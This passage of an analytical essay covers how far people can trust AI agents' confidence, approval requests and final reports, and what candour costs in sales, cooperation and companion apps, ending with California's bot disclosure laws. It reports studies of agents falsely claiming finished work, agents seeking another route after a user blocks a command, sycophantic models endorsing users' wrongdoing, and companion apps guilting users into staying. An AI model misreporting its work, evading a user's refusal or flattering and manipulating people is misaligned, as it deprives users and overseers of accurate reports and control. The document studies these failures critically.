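That result supports a suggestion by Rabanser and colleagues that users might judge agents better from measured reliability than from the agents' stated confidence. Suppose a model succeeds on 35% of tasks and states 73% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.37, while a user who assumed 35% for every task would get a better score of 0.23. The shop owner would also make a better decision with the measured rate, because they would not accept the repair unchecked.

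A single success rate leaves out much of what she needs to know, so Rabanser and colleagues measure several kinds of consistency and predictability. Besides checking whether repeated runs end in the same outcome, they compare the actions an agent takes. Agents repeated the same mix of actions much more reliably than the same order, which makes their work harder to audit. For costs, the score is:

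resource consistency = exp(−standard deviation ÷ mean)

The ratio is averaged over resources such as money and time. If a repair costs 10 on average with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 0.61. If the standard deviation is 20, the score falls to 0.14 and the owner can't set a sensible budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a more capable model isn't always the safer choice.

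An agent's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score of the confidence ratings it gave after finishing. A buyer could use this score to decide how much weight to give the agent's own forecasts.

Nobody in that study showed the figures to users, so the question remains open. Measured reliability also comes from other people's tasks, a weakness that a good forecast wouldn't have. The customer-service results, for example, rest on 26 airline tasks, and refund software may be harder. A sensible design would start from the measured rate for similar jobs and let the agent adjust it only if its past adjustments had proved informative.

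### Plans and requests for approval

Before the agent changes anything, it can show the owner a plan or ask her to approve individual actions. An honest request would make clear what the action will change, whether she can undo it and why the job requires it, but most requests contain far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative displays, such as plans and previews of edited files, appear with the less common kinds of approval. The most common request shows only a raw command on one line.

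Such a line can hide almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a full description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, the information needed may lie outside that action. For instance, sending a file to a supplier is harmless unless the agent copied customers' card numbers into it ten steps earlier.

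Frequent requests for approval make the problem worse because people stop reading them. The study of file damage found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents it examined. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. These reports don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, since people rarely report sessions that go well.

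*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent which asks more often can be less safe, because its user has limited attention. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions, three of them harmful. If it asks about all 300, the user might tire and stop each harmful one only 20% of the time, or 0.6 on average. If it asks about only five, including two of the harmful ones, she might read carefully and stop each of those two 90% of the time, or 1.8 on average. Asking less stops more harmful actions, even though she never sees one of the three. But this depends on the agent picking the right five, and an agent that misjudges its own work may also misjudge which actions are risky.

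Users may therefore approve actions out of habit, which can look like trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against tools that use past approvals to predict what a user will permit, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry when approving. Refusals can be ambiguous too. An owner who blocks one command may think she has ruled out the outcome, but agents often look for another way to reach it.

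Experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be supervising the overall direction of the work instead of judging each command, though the data can't show whether they catch more mistakes.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent permission requests was often an AI reviewer that users had little control over. Approving a plan replaces many decisions with one, but that decision is informed only if the agent asks again before departing from the plan. Users could also write reusable rules in plain language, an approach that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets out to test.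 The shop owner might require the agent to ask before it issues any real refund. She would then see few requests and have a reason to read each one.

Software outside the agent should enforce the rule that it ask before acting, because the agent can lose the instruction. OpenClaw, for example, lost Yue's. If an agent can fail to ask, users can't treat the lack of a request as evidence that its actions are harmless.

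### Final reports

At the end, the agent reports that it has fixed the refund fault and that all tests pass. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports, taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents, with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

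They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result somewhere other than where the user had asked. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version. Both checks had really passed, so a user who verified only the check would have accepted the false claim.

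These corrections took a median of three further messages from the user, and some took many more. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably under-represents false claims that are hard to check, such as a wrong explanation for a fault.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models the tedious but feasible task of reviewing every file in a collection small enough for them to process at once. Agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs, even though the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted to a gap in only 20%.

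At most 47% of the claims of a complete review were true, and that figure assumes every agent that covered all the files made the claim. The claim therefore did little to distinguish complete reviews from incomplete ones. It also concealed real failures, since agents that made it falsely missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew to look further.

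The researchers chose large, complicated collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to ordinary jobs. The pattern also appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build or improve other agents. The record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure, so the shop owner can usually believe a report that the job is unfinished, but she should check a claim that it is done.

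A report is easier to check if it lists what the agent changed, which tests it ran on which version, and what it left undone. Each claim could link to the part of the record that supports it. For the refund software, the agent could write "I tested refunds by card but not by gift voucher" instead of "all tests pass", so the owner would know what still needs testing.

### Training agents to admit unfinished work

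Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce false reports. Graders may reward a convincing summary without checking the work, so models learn to write convincing summaries. Or the training tasks may be so easy that models always finish them, in which case the reward never distinguishes finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. Having graders inspect the record of the work would address the first problem, and including tasks long enough that models sometimes leave them incomplete would address the second.

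The greater the reward for honestly reporting partial work, the less often a grader needs to check an agent's reports. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a claim of completion that the grader believes, −1 for a false claim that the grader detects, and 0.3 for an honest report of partial work. If the grader checks a share q of reports, a false claim scores 1 − 2q on average, so an honest report scores higher only when q is above 35%. If partial work scored 0, the grader would have to check more than half of the reports.

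According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews, including explicit false claims in 48%. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so these figures don't show whether it helped. But learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

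### Who should check the work

An agent's judgement of its own work is another unreliable signal. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65% on the group's grading scale. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. So if the shop owner asks the agent to choose between its own repair and a contractor's, its recommendation is weak evidence of which is better.

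Using a different company's model as the reviewer may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were both overconfident whichever patches they reviewed. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Reviewers do better when they check each claim against the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they had it extract each claim and check for the kinds of error they had catalogued, those figures rose to 87% and 91%.

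## What candour costs in sales, cooperation and engagement

Companies that build AI systems can lose money by making them more honest. A sales bot that says it is a bot may sell less, a chatbot that contradicts people may get lower ratings, and a companion app that lets users leave gets fewer messages. Researchers have measured all three effects, though mostly within single conversations.

### Sales calls

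The most cited figure comes from a field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call offering a loan renewal from either a chatbot or a human worker. Some customers never learned that the caller was a bot, while others learned it at the start of the call, after the conversation or after buying (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*).

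When the bots didn't disclose that they were bots, they sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The disclosure correctly told people that the caller was a bot, but it may have made them judge its ability less accurately, since the same bot could match a proficient worker. But the researchers measured its ability to sell, and a borrower cares more about whether the loan suits her. Some of the lost sales may have been loans that customers were right to refuse.

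Luo and colleagues found that the loss was smaller when the bot disclosed late or when the customer had used AI before. Late disclosure is a poor remedy because the customer learns the truth too late to use it in deciding. The effect of experience is more encouraging and suggests that the loss should have shrunk as AI became familiar.

Other field experiments have found smaller losses. Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls in which a freight platform's voice bot asked 11,000 truck drivers in China whether they could take a load. Some versions of the bot introduced themselves as AI, and some added interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "um". The table shows estimates from their online appendix, in percentage points relative to a bot that did neither.

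| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure made drivers less likely to respond but hardly changed how many intended to take the order. Many of the drivers it put off would probably have declined anyway. The stakes were also lower than in the loan calls, because a human would ring back later to discuss the price.

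The human-sounding fillers more than offset the effect of the disclosure. This helps the platform but raises a problem of honesty, because a bot that says "um" isn't searching for a word. The fillers made drivers more willing to accept a load but gave them no information about the load or the bot's reliability.

Familiarity with AI hasn't removed the penalty everywhere. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment, run from November 2024 to August 2025, with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform. Users saw review summaries that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human editor, or unlabelled. With balanced summaries, the AI label increased engagement early in the decision but reduced purchases later, compared with the same text without a label. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so buyers had good reason to check their sources carefully before paying.

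The most recent commercial evidence is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent his company sells, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Javo's chat window displayed the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who talked to Javo made a purchase or booking or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. A sales agent that discloses it is an AI can therefore match human staff, at least among people willing to talk to it.

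But Javo always carried the label, so the trial can't measure the label's effect. Visitors who dislike bots may have ignored the chat window, and the comparison leaves them out. Website visitors also choose to start a conversation, while the borrowers in the 2019 experiment received an unexpected call.

A conversation with Javo costs 1.8% as much as one with human staff, which changes a shop's incentive to conceal that its seller is a bot. Suppose a sale earns the shop 50, a conversation with a human seller costs 5, and both the human and an unlabelled bot sell to 11.2% of customers. The shop then earns 0.60 per conversation with the human and 5.51 with the bot. If labelling the bot cut its sales by 80%, the shop would still earn 1.03 per conversation. It can therefore profit by replacing its staff with a labelled bot, but it would earn about five times as much if it then removed the label.

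### Cooperation with a known machine

AI agents increasingly negotiate and share work with people, which requires cooperation more than persuasion. Economists often study cooperation using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot that learned as it played. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from that of participants' beliefs about the partner.

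People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which erased the bots' advantage. This drop was not significant in the first round, but it became significant in the second and third, even after the partner had cooperated, and lasted until the end of the game.

People's reluctance also lowered their own earnings, since those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made almost no difference.

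They then ask whether society might let machines hide their nature for the sake of efficiency, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone at a blind audition knows about the screen, and it hides only facts that don't affect the music. But a person may have good reasons to care whether her partner is a machine, such as wanting to know who is responsible if it breaks a promise.

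Disclosure can also help a good machine once people have time to learn. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people. In each round, an investor with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The gift tripled in value, and the chosen candidate decided how much to return. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

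In the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans in the same groups returned 11.4, so an investor gained about 9 points from a bot and 1.4 from a human. Yet when candidates were unlabelled, investors chose bots and humans about equally often. They partly attributed the bots' high returns to humans and the humans' low returns to bots, and they underestimated the bots' returns by more than 5 points.

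With labels, investors at first avoided the bots, choosing them 36% of the time and humans 53%. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The labels let investors learn separately what each kind of partner was like, which they could not do without them. Labels would also have exposed stingy bots, so a company benefits from this kind of candour only if its product is good.

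In a longer, 18-round version, people also came to favour unlabelled bots, but more people stopped investing. Jiang and colleagues found that investors with less accurate beliefs about returns were more likely to withdraw. Concealment can therefore reduce trust in everyone, including humans.

Conversation may remove the initial penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or with another person. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average.

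Two players who always cooperate can expect 150 points each. If one defects from the start and the other then never cooperates again, the defector can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Against a partner who never retaliates, constant defection earns 5 × 37 = 185. It therefore matters a great deal whether people expect a machine to retaliate or think they can exploit it.

Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the AI than with a human, though the difference was borderline significant and faded in later games.

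These results show that people will cooperate with a machine when they know it is one, but they don't show that the label no longer reduces cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of humans who played without chatting, so the old penalty might still appear when players don't chat. GPT-5.2 also opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, which may have offset any reluctance people felt because they knew it was a machine.

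Other recent experiments suggest that people still exploit artificial agents. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found that people cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans in repeated games, but not in single ones. They were more likely to defect against a machine they expected to cooperate. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment with 1,152 people, agents with a "cooperative" persona got less cooperation than humans. Agents with a "fair" persona got as much as humans, although they sometimes broke their promises.

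The penalty may also depend on whether people can tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three humans and a bot labelled as either human or AI. Players chose how much of 100 tokens to contribute to a shared pot and saw only the group's total. The label made no significant difference to contributions, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens. An AI that joins a large team may therefore lose little by disclosing what it is, while one that negotiates face to face may have to earn cooperation through its behaviour.

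### Why training favours agreement

A company can decide whether to label a bot, but nobody has to decide to make a chatbot flatter people. Ordinary training can do it. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

and adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. A second term keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. With both terms, the ideal result is

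new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r ÷ β)

where a smaller β allows training to change the chatbot more.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose a chatbot is initially equally likely to agree with a user or to correct her, and raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², about 7.4, and the chatbot then agrees 88% of the time.

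In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a large set of human comparisons of answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Confident or warm answers can benefit in the same way, because a rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads.

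Rewarding commercial success creates a similar pressure. Tannenbaum describes how his company trained Javo on pairs of replies from real sales conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Customers will often leave after being told "This sofa probably won't fit your room", even when that is the most useful thing the seller could say.

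The company added 34,000 training examples that taught Javo limits, including making no claims absent from the shop's catalogue and disclosing that it is an AI when asked. Returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within thresholds the company had set beforehand. Tracking these three measures would catch many lies, but a seller can stay within all three thresholds and still fail to mention that a cheaper product would do.

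### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company completed the release on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

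The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers, but it didn't publish an experiment that isolated their effect.

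Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

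Measuring whether people like a model can't detect sycophancy, because people like being agreed with. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measures look good.

### Advice that takes the user's side

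Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether flattery affects what people do after asking for advice. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the writer's side in about half the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

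They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic AI affirmed what the person had done, and the comparison AI did not.

People who got the sycophantic version of the model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattery was therefore a dishonest signal of the model's quality as an adviser.

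The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the chatbot, so people who were in the right should have been about equally common in both groups. The extra conviction among those who used the sycophantic version therefore came from the chatbot, not from the merits of their cases. Encouragement may still help someone who apologises too readily, and an adviser who hears one side of a quarrel can't always tell who is in the right. The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation and didn't establish whether people went on to apologise less.

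### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

Companion chatbots are designed to keep up a relationship, and the interests of the user and the company diverge most plainly at the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular apps responded when someone tried to leave. They had a language model play the user, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app.

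Across five apps, about 37% of the replies contained an emotional appeal. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photo the companion could show them. A few described the character physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve users' wellbeing, made no such appeals.

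The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended this. A model might produce such lines without any instruction because it imitates romantic fiction or because its training rewards long conversations. Intent matters when assigning blame, but it makes little difference to the user. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without these appeals.

The researchers then tested the appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple exaggerates the effect, because people who get a polite farewell after saying goodbye write almost nothing more. Still, the result shows that a single sentence can delay people who have already decided to leave.

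These users stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In the usage figures, three more messages protesting at being made to feel guilty count the same as three more sent for pleasure.

### Whether candour pays in the long run

The strongest commercial argument for candour is that manipulated customers eventually leave. In the last of De Freitas's experiments, the appeals that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated, and left them more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. These effects were strongest when the wording was clingy or coercive.

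A company could easily miss that emotional appeals reduce total use by driving users away. Suppose an app loses 5% of its users each month, so the average user stays for 20 months. Emotional appeals raise monthly use by 10% but increase the monthly loss to 6%, which shortens the average stay to 16.7 months. Total use per person falls from 20 months' worth at the original rate to 18.3. But a two-week test would show a gain of nearly 10%, and the company would adopt the appeals.

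Costly failures can have the same effect on sales. Suppose a pushy agent sells to 12 customers in 100 and a frank one to 11, but customers return 20% of what the pushy agent sells and 5% of what the frank one sells. If a sale that lasts earns 50 and a return costs 20, the pushy agent earns 432 and the frank one about 512. Tannenbaum's trial partly avoids this error by subtracting refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after it ended, but it would not detect customers who kept the product, regretted buying it and never came back.

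These calculations show that candour can be profitable, but not that it usually is. De Freitas and his colleagues measured whether people intended to leave, but people often stay with products that annoy them. Customers may even defend a flattering product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing a model they found warmer, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. A company that sells a loan once also has less to lose from a disappointed customer than one that sells a monthly subscription, because it depends less on repeat business.

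Some users want the illusion, which makes it harder to treat engagement as a harm. Gausen and colleagues note that these users want a consistent personality, a memory of earlier conversations and emotional responsiveness, and that much the same features also help fraudsters impersonate people. There is also some evidence of benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use.

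This is a good reason not to interrupt a story the user has chosen. It is a much weaker defence of a character pleading with her when she leaves, because she has stepped out of the story to say she wants to do something else. The character could be sad to see her go and still say goodnight. The exception is a user who asks for a clingy character, which an app could offer as an option rather than the default.

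There is much less evidence about lasting effects than about single conversations. The loan and freight experiments measured how people responded to a phone call, and the cooperation games, the experiments on sycophantic advice and the farewell experiments tested people in one sitting. These studies show people's first reactions to a signal. Jiang's investors reversed their preference within ten rounds, so even the direction of a first reaction can fail to predict what people do once they have learned more.

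The car-sales and Javo trials lasted nine and five months, but they mainly recorded purchases and revenue. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the wellbeing of 981 people asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or voice. By the end, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

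The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the AI more. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit. To measure the effects of candour, a company would have to randomly assign users to a franker or a more flattering version for several months, then compare how many stayed, how they were doing and whether they were glad they had taken its advice.

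## Disclosure laws and whether their notices work

In the sales example above, a shop earned about five times as much from an unlabelled bot as from a labelled one, so it had little reason to label the bot voluntarily. Legislators in California, other US states and the European Union have responded with disclosure rules. Most require a company to notify people that they are dealing with an AI. A few also prohibit false claims about ability, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist.

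### California's 2018 bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), the state's first law on the subject, took effect in July 2019 and is narrow. It prohibits people from using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

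A prosecutor has to prove that whoever uses the bot intended both to mislead people about what it is and to deceive them about the content of what it tells them. A company whose chatbot is called Jane could reply that it chose the name to be friendly and that everything Jane told customers about the product was true. The deception must also be meant to make a sale or influence a vote, so the law doesn't cover a bot that poses as human only to keep a lonely person talking.

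The law counts an online account as a bot only if it is automated and people produce almost none of what it does or posts. It may therefore not cover a fraudster who writes half the messages himself. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application, so the law probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls like those in the loan and freight experiments.

The law's prohibition applies to a bot on a small shop's website as much as to one on a social network. Its size threshold, 10 million monthly US visitors, helps define an "online platform", a term that matters only in a clause that exempts those platforms' service providers, including web hosts, from any duty.

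Disclosure is a complete defence under this law, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. A labelled bot that makes false claims about a product doesn't break the bot law, though it may still break false advertising laws.

The statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) advised businesses that private individuals couldn't sue under it, but that California's Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. Five years after the statute took effect, *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) still described the path to enforcement as unclear, and the statute has yet to produce a well-known case.

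The main weakness is enforcement, not the size of the fine. In the sales example, concealing the label earned the shop about 4.50 more per conversation. If those are dollars and each conversation counts as a violation, a $2,500 fine makes concealment unprofitable once the chance of being fined exceeds about one in 560. But a customer who never learns that she talked to a bot won't complain, and a prosecutor who does hear about it still has to prove intent.

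### Free-speech objections

The law is narrow partly because civil-liberties groups fought earlier drafts. One draft would have given large platforms 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot and, if it was, to label or remove it. The digital-rights group EFF objected that platforms would have labelled or deleted the accounts of innocent people, and legislators dropped the requirement. *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the final version as narrow enough to be a possible template for other states.

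*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) contains the most developed criticism of bot disclosure laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. The paper identifies three ways in which disclosure laws could conflict with the First Amendment or with free expression more generally.

Their first objection is that the notice fits the harm poorly. A law that covers every bot also covers artistic ones such as @MagicRealismBot, which posts ideas for strange stories, and part of the appeal of such accounts is wondering whether a person writes them. Yet the same law would do little about bots that pad a politician's following or flood a hashtag with nonsense. These harms come from the number of bots, and ten thousand labelled bots can still push a topic up a list of trends.

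A legislature can avoid the problem with art by limiting the law to sales and elections, as California did. But the law then singles out speech by its subject, so the state can no longer defend it as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking, such as a limit on concert volume. The state has to justify compelling the notice. Lamo and Calo think it usually can for commercial bots, since regulators already require paid influencers to disclose who pays them. Elections are harder, because nobody can draw a clear line between electioneering and ordinary political opinion. *I Smell a Bot* suggests expanding the commercial part of the law so that the law looks less targeted at political speech.

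Enforcement could also expose anonymous speakers, whose political leaflets the Supreme Court has protected since 1960. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric account that keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an illegal bot. The prosecutor can investigate only by finding whoever is behind the account. A person behind it would have to prove she is human, and she may be unable to do so without revealing her name. In 2019, she could still have proved it by holding a conversation, but as Lamo and Calo predicted, bots have improved enough that this no longer works.

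Finally, a label makes it possible to sort and block everything bots write. A platform might ban all bots to avoid disputes, and a foreign government could use American labels to filter out automated criticism of itself.

These objections are much stronger for anonymous social media accounts than for the systems most people now talk to. Everybody knows which company runs an airline's chatbot, so requiring a label on it exposes nobody, and the airline has no artistic reason to hide that it is a bot. Lamo and Calo accept this kind of rule. They recommend using existing law first, then regulating specific kinds of bot to address specific harms. California's later laws have mostly taken this approach, although the state first considered a much broader law.

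### The failed attempt to cover every bot

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed both the intent requirement and the restriction to sales and votes. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it disclosed that it was a bot in its first communication, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't otherwise mislead people about its identity. The duty to answer truthfully is close to the standard Gausen and colleagues later proposed for models. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025 and it didn't become law.

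EFF argued that a rule covering harmless bots served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The campaign group Oakland Privacy wanted the law to stay focused on deceptive bots. One of its members had built a bot that posted a notice whenever a Bay Area council was about to discuss surveillance technology, and the group expected whistleblowers to find uses for bots too.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025), replied that a language model's output is only weakly connected to any human's speech, since programmers don't choose its words. It also noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements and that the bill didn't restrict what bots could discuss. The committee's amendments limited the bill to autonomous bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which would have exempted cartoon characters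 in games.

The amendments answer the free-speech objection more persuasively than the argument about weak human authorship, because their narrower definition limits the duty to disclose to cases where somebody might form a false belief. The authorship argument is less persuasive because the bill would have required the notice from the person using the bot, who has free-speech rights whatever the legal status of a model's output.

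The committee conceded that criminals probably wouldn't disclose, but expected labels on honest bots to make people more aware of bots in general. The labels could backfire. Suppose that of 1,000 accounts, 500 belong to people, 450 to honest bots and 50 to fraudulent bots. Without labels, a randomly chosen account has a 5% chance of being a fraudulent bot. Once the honest bots have labels, an unlabelled account has a 9% chance, because 50 of the 550 unlabelled accounts are fraudulent bots. Someone who has learned that bots must identify themselves may trust unlabelled accounts more, even though those accounts are now more likely to be fraudulent.

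### Companion chatbots and children

California had more success with laws for particular products. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it, it may include some general-purpose chatbots.

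SB 243 requires the operator to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. The 2018 law depends instead on the intent of whoever runs the bot, which is harder to prove and a worse test of whether a signal is honest. But SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply its test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advised that companies might want to give the notice even where they thought most users didn't need it.

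That advice reflects the law's other innovation, an express right to sue, which Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes as the first in a state AI law. Someone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act, and can seek their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, whether or not the child might be misled. It must also remind the child at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

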